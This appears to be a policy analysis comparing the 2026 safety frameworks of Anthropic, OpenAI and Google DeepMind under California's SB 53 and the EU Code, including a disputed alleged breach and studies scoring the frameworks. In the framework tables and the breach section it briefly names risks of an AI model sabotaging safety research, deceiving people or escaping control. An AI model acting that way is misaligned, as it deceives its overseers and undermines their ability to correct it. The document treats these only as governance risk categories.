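Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two safety frameworks. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under California law and the public summary of the one it uses for the EU Code. It also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it says "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

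Google DeepMind still has a single document. In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, tentatively welcomes this and considers it unnecessary for the other companies to have split theirs.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework lets a company promise regulators less than it promises the public. If the company departs from the voluntary policy, it probably hasn't broken the duty to follow its legal framework, although California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the separation also lets a company set an ambitious goal without risking a fine whenever it falls short.

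The legal documents cover some dangers that the voluntary policies leave out, so they are not just weaker copies. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations. The company's compliance framework covers all three.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is similar. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk. Three months later, the EU's Code put harmful manipulation on its main list of risks, which seems to be why OpenAI's legal framework now includes it. But the Code hasn't yet led to a test for it. OpenAI sets no thresholds for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

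### How the promises changed

The tables below compare earlier and current versions. *Effective compute* is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

**Anthropic**

| | 2023–2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; two levels for automating AI research | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; one level for automating research |
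| Named tests | Some set in advance until October 2024 | None |
| Test frequency | Every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months, later six | No interval for tests; a risk report every three to six months |
| Outside testing | Expert input on assessments | Review of risk reports, compulsory only in narrow conditions |
| Escape clause | Could lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | Presents the strongest safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry |

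Anthropic removed many of the details from its safety policy in October 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect. The first version had specified tests in advance, devoted 1% of computing power to elicitation and required a sixfold safety margin. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that the science couldn't support a precise margin.

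According to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company also finished one round of tests three days past its own deadline that year, which gave staff time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Under SB 53, a delay like this could count as a violation even if it improved the testing, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep dates out of a framework.

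The biggest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It also dropped its promise to secure its model weights against state-level attackers, which had applied regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and added risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. An outside review is compulsory only if the published report omits something important and the model could either replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The trust that helps govern the company can also ask for one.

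**OpenAI**

| | Preparedness Framework, 2023–2025 | Legal framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | From 2025, two levels each for biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement | Three levels each for cyber, weapons and loss of control |
| Named tests | None; automated tests and deeper reviews | None; automated tests with preset scores, weighed with other evidence |
| Test frequency | In 2023, at every doubling of effective compute | Before release, with a decision every six months on whether to update the report |
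| Outside testing | Where OpenAI thought it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Escape clause | From 2025, could adjust requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | None |

The legal document is clearly stricter in only one row, the escape clause. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to change its own requirements in response to a less careful rival, provided overall risk did not rise. The legal framework prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, whatever rivals do, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The Code requires outside evaluation, with two exemptions. The legal framework's wording on outside experts seems looser, though the fuller version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may say more.

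**Google DeepMind**

| | 2024–2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels for "severe" harm | Adds lower levels for "significant" harm |
| Named tests | "Early warning evaluations", without a fixed list | The same |
| Test frequency | In 2024, an aim of every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training | Normally before a model's first release; for later versions, only after a material gain in ability |
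| Outside testing | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |
| Escape clause | Adoption could depend on whether rivals did the same | A rival's weak safeguards can count in favour of release |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) improves on the earlier versions. It calls for earlier action on some dangers and recommends stronger security for models that people could misuse. But the GovAI commentary finds that the new threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only replaces the word "severe" with "significant", and the framework doesn't explain what this changes in practice. The framework also lets the company reason that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public.

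All three developers once linked retesting to a set increase in effective compute, but none of the 2026 documents in the tables does. Developers may still test as often as before, but outsiders can no longer use that interval to check whether they test often enough.

### The first alleged breach

A month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said a high rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

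OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked it, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

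The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the episode remains an allegation. Even with the facts mostly agreed, a court applying SB 53 would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote for its own staff, and then decide whether indirect tests were good enough.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because the Preparedness Framework linked particular safeguards to a particular rating. In the legal framework it published less than four months later, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and leaves decisions about thresholds to a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. An outsider would find it much harder to show a breach of those terms. Critics of enforcement would predict this change, but the timing doesn't prove that the dispute caused it, since Anthropic had created a separate legal document before the dispute began.

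### Low scores and shared wording

Even the older frameworks contained few firm commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' documents on 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risk, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the gap isn't due to missing science.

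Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which a fixed list of hazards can't cover. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account.

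The researchers acknowledge that the scores record whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, and that scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, a co-author, also led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark. It may be unfair to compare AI developers with an industry that has had decades of accidents to learn from. But the study came out just before SB 53 took effect, so repeating it on the 2026 documents would show whether the commitments had become weaker.

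The Code has given developers a common vocabulary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer can copy, with notes showing which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. OpenAI's legal framework defines the risks of cyberattacks and weapons in nearly the same words as the template. Both documents also give the same three exceptions to a six-monthly review, such as when the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. Both were working from the Code, so these similarities don't necessarily mean that OpenAI copied METR.

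There is less agreement on measurable thresholds. In the August 2025 version of its template, METR suggests treating a model as dangerous if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. OpenAI's middle level for cyber instead refers to automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A regulator could more easily compare two developers' descriptions of a danger than tell whether they would treat the same model alike. METR also warns against reading the template as a recommendation, and doubts that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

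### A judgement about biology

Even if every framework had clearer wording, much would still depend on judgement. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it offers to approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations, had not crossed the company's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop and use a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, expertise that only a few hundred people in the world have, and a weapon that could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Nobody could responsibly test this directly, because the test teams would have to try to make the weapon. Evaluators can use harmless tasks or ask specialists to judge the model's work, but someone then has to decide how much to infer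 from the results about the real danger.

The Hong trial tested a much easier question, about novices and known laboratory techniques, and the answer was still uncertain. Explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, because its models passed most quick biology tests, but that these results didn't show the risk was high either. It added that laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time the studies finish.

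In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. If each model is slightly better than the last, evaluators can see the threshold approaching. A sudden jump would give no such warning, so they would have to recognise it in the new model itself.

Anthropic had revised this threshold in May, less than six months before applying it to Mythos 5.2. It said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind, which may well be true. But a company that writes the threshold, chooses the evidence and judges the result has several chances to reach a convenient answer. California could check whether Anthropic had done what its legal framework describes and reported it honestly, but it would need its own biologists to check whether the judgement was right.

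### Law, rivals and stronger models

The dates help separate the effect of law from other causes. Anthropic dropped its preset tests in 2024 because it had learned how quickly they went out of date. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, before the final EU Code and SB 53 existed. Companies may have expected regulation by then, but competition is the more obvious explanation.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but probably not because it feared fines. It had already put its legal commitments in the compliance framework, so changing the voluntary policy did little to reduce its legal risk. The company blamed unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could provide alone. These are its own explanations, but the last is plausible, since the RAND Corporation considered the highest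 level of security for model weights currently impossible.

Stronger models also make firm promises harder to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, a capability that was then one of its thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Such tests had been easier to interpret when models failed them badly.

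The law's influence is clearest in the separate legal documents, the wider lists of hazards and the shared definitions. It may also have encouraged vague wording, although the voluntary policies were becoming vaguer anyway. None of this shows that developers test less. To find out whether they do, someone would have to compare the tests, attempts and staff time behind models released before and after January 2026. Developers below California's revenue threshold could be a rough comparison group, but few of them train models near the frontier.

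### Whether a smaller promise is worth more

A promise may do little good if the company will drop it when keeping it becomes expensive. Suppose a promise to pause would do ten units of good if kept, but the company would keep it only one time in ten. A legal duty to publish an honest risk assessment might do two units of good, and the company might comply nine times in ten. The legal duty is then worth 1.8 units on average, and the promise to pause is worth 1. The promise is worth more than the duty only if the chance that the company would keep it is above 18%.

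Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they note that an escape clause had always made the old commitment conditional. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably, particularly because the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. They still worry that dropping the commitment makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, because breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted attention and perhaps regulators. Other developers might also copy the weaker commitments without publishing similar risk reports.

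Developers can test more honestly when the results have smaller consequences. Under its old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because it would then have faced costly safeguards or a pause. If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold for new weapons, the current policy would have required Anthropic to extend its existing level of protection to more uses and share the most worrying threats with policymakers. Those requirements are light enough that the company can admit a crossing. As with security laboratories that avoid finding faults, the evidence may improve when a bad result has milder consequences, but someone else then has to decide whether the response is strong enough.

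A smaller promise also loses its advantage if the company can keep weakening it. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic correctly said the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Developers can still abandon them openly by publishing a new framework with reasons. The EU Code provides more protection because it requires a framework to remain state of the art. If OpenAI weakened its definition of a dangerous hacking model, California could insist on an explanation, whereas the EU's AI Office could argue that the new definition fell below that standard.
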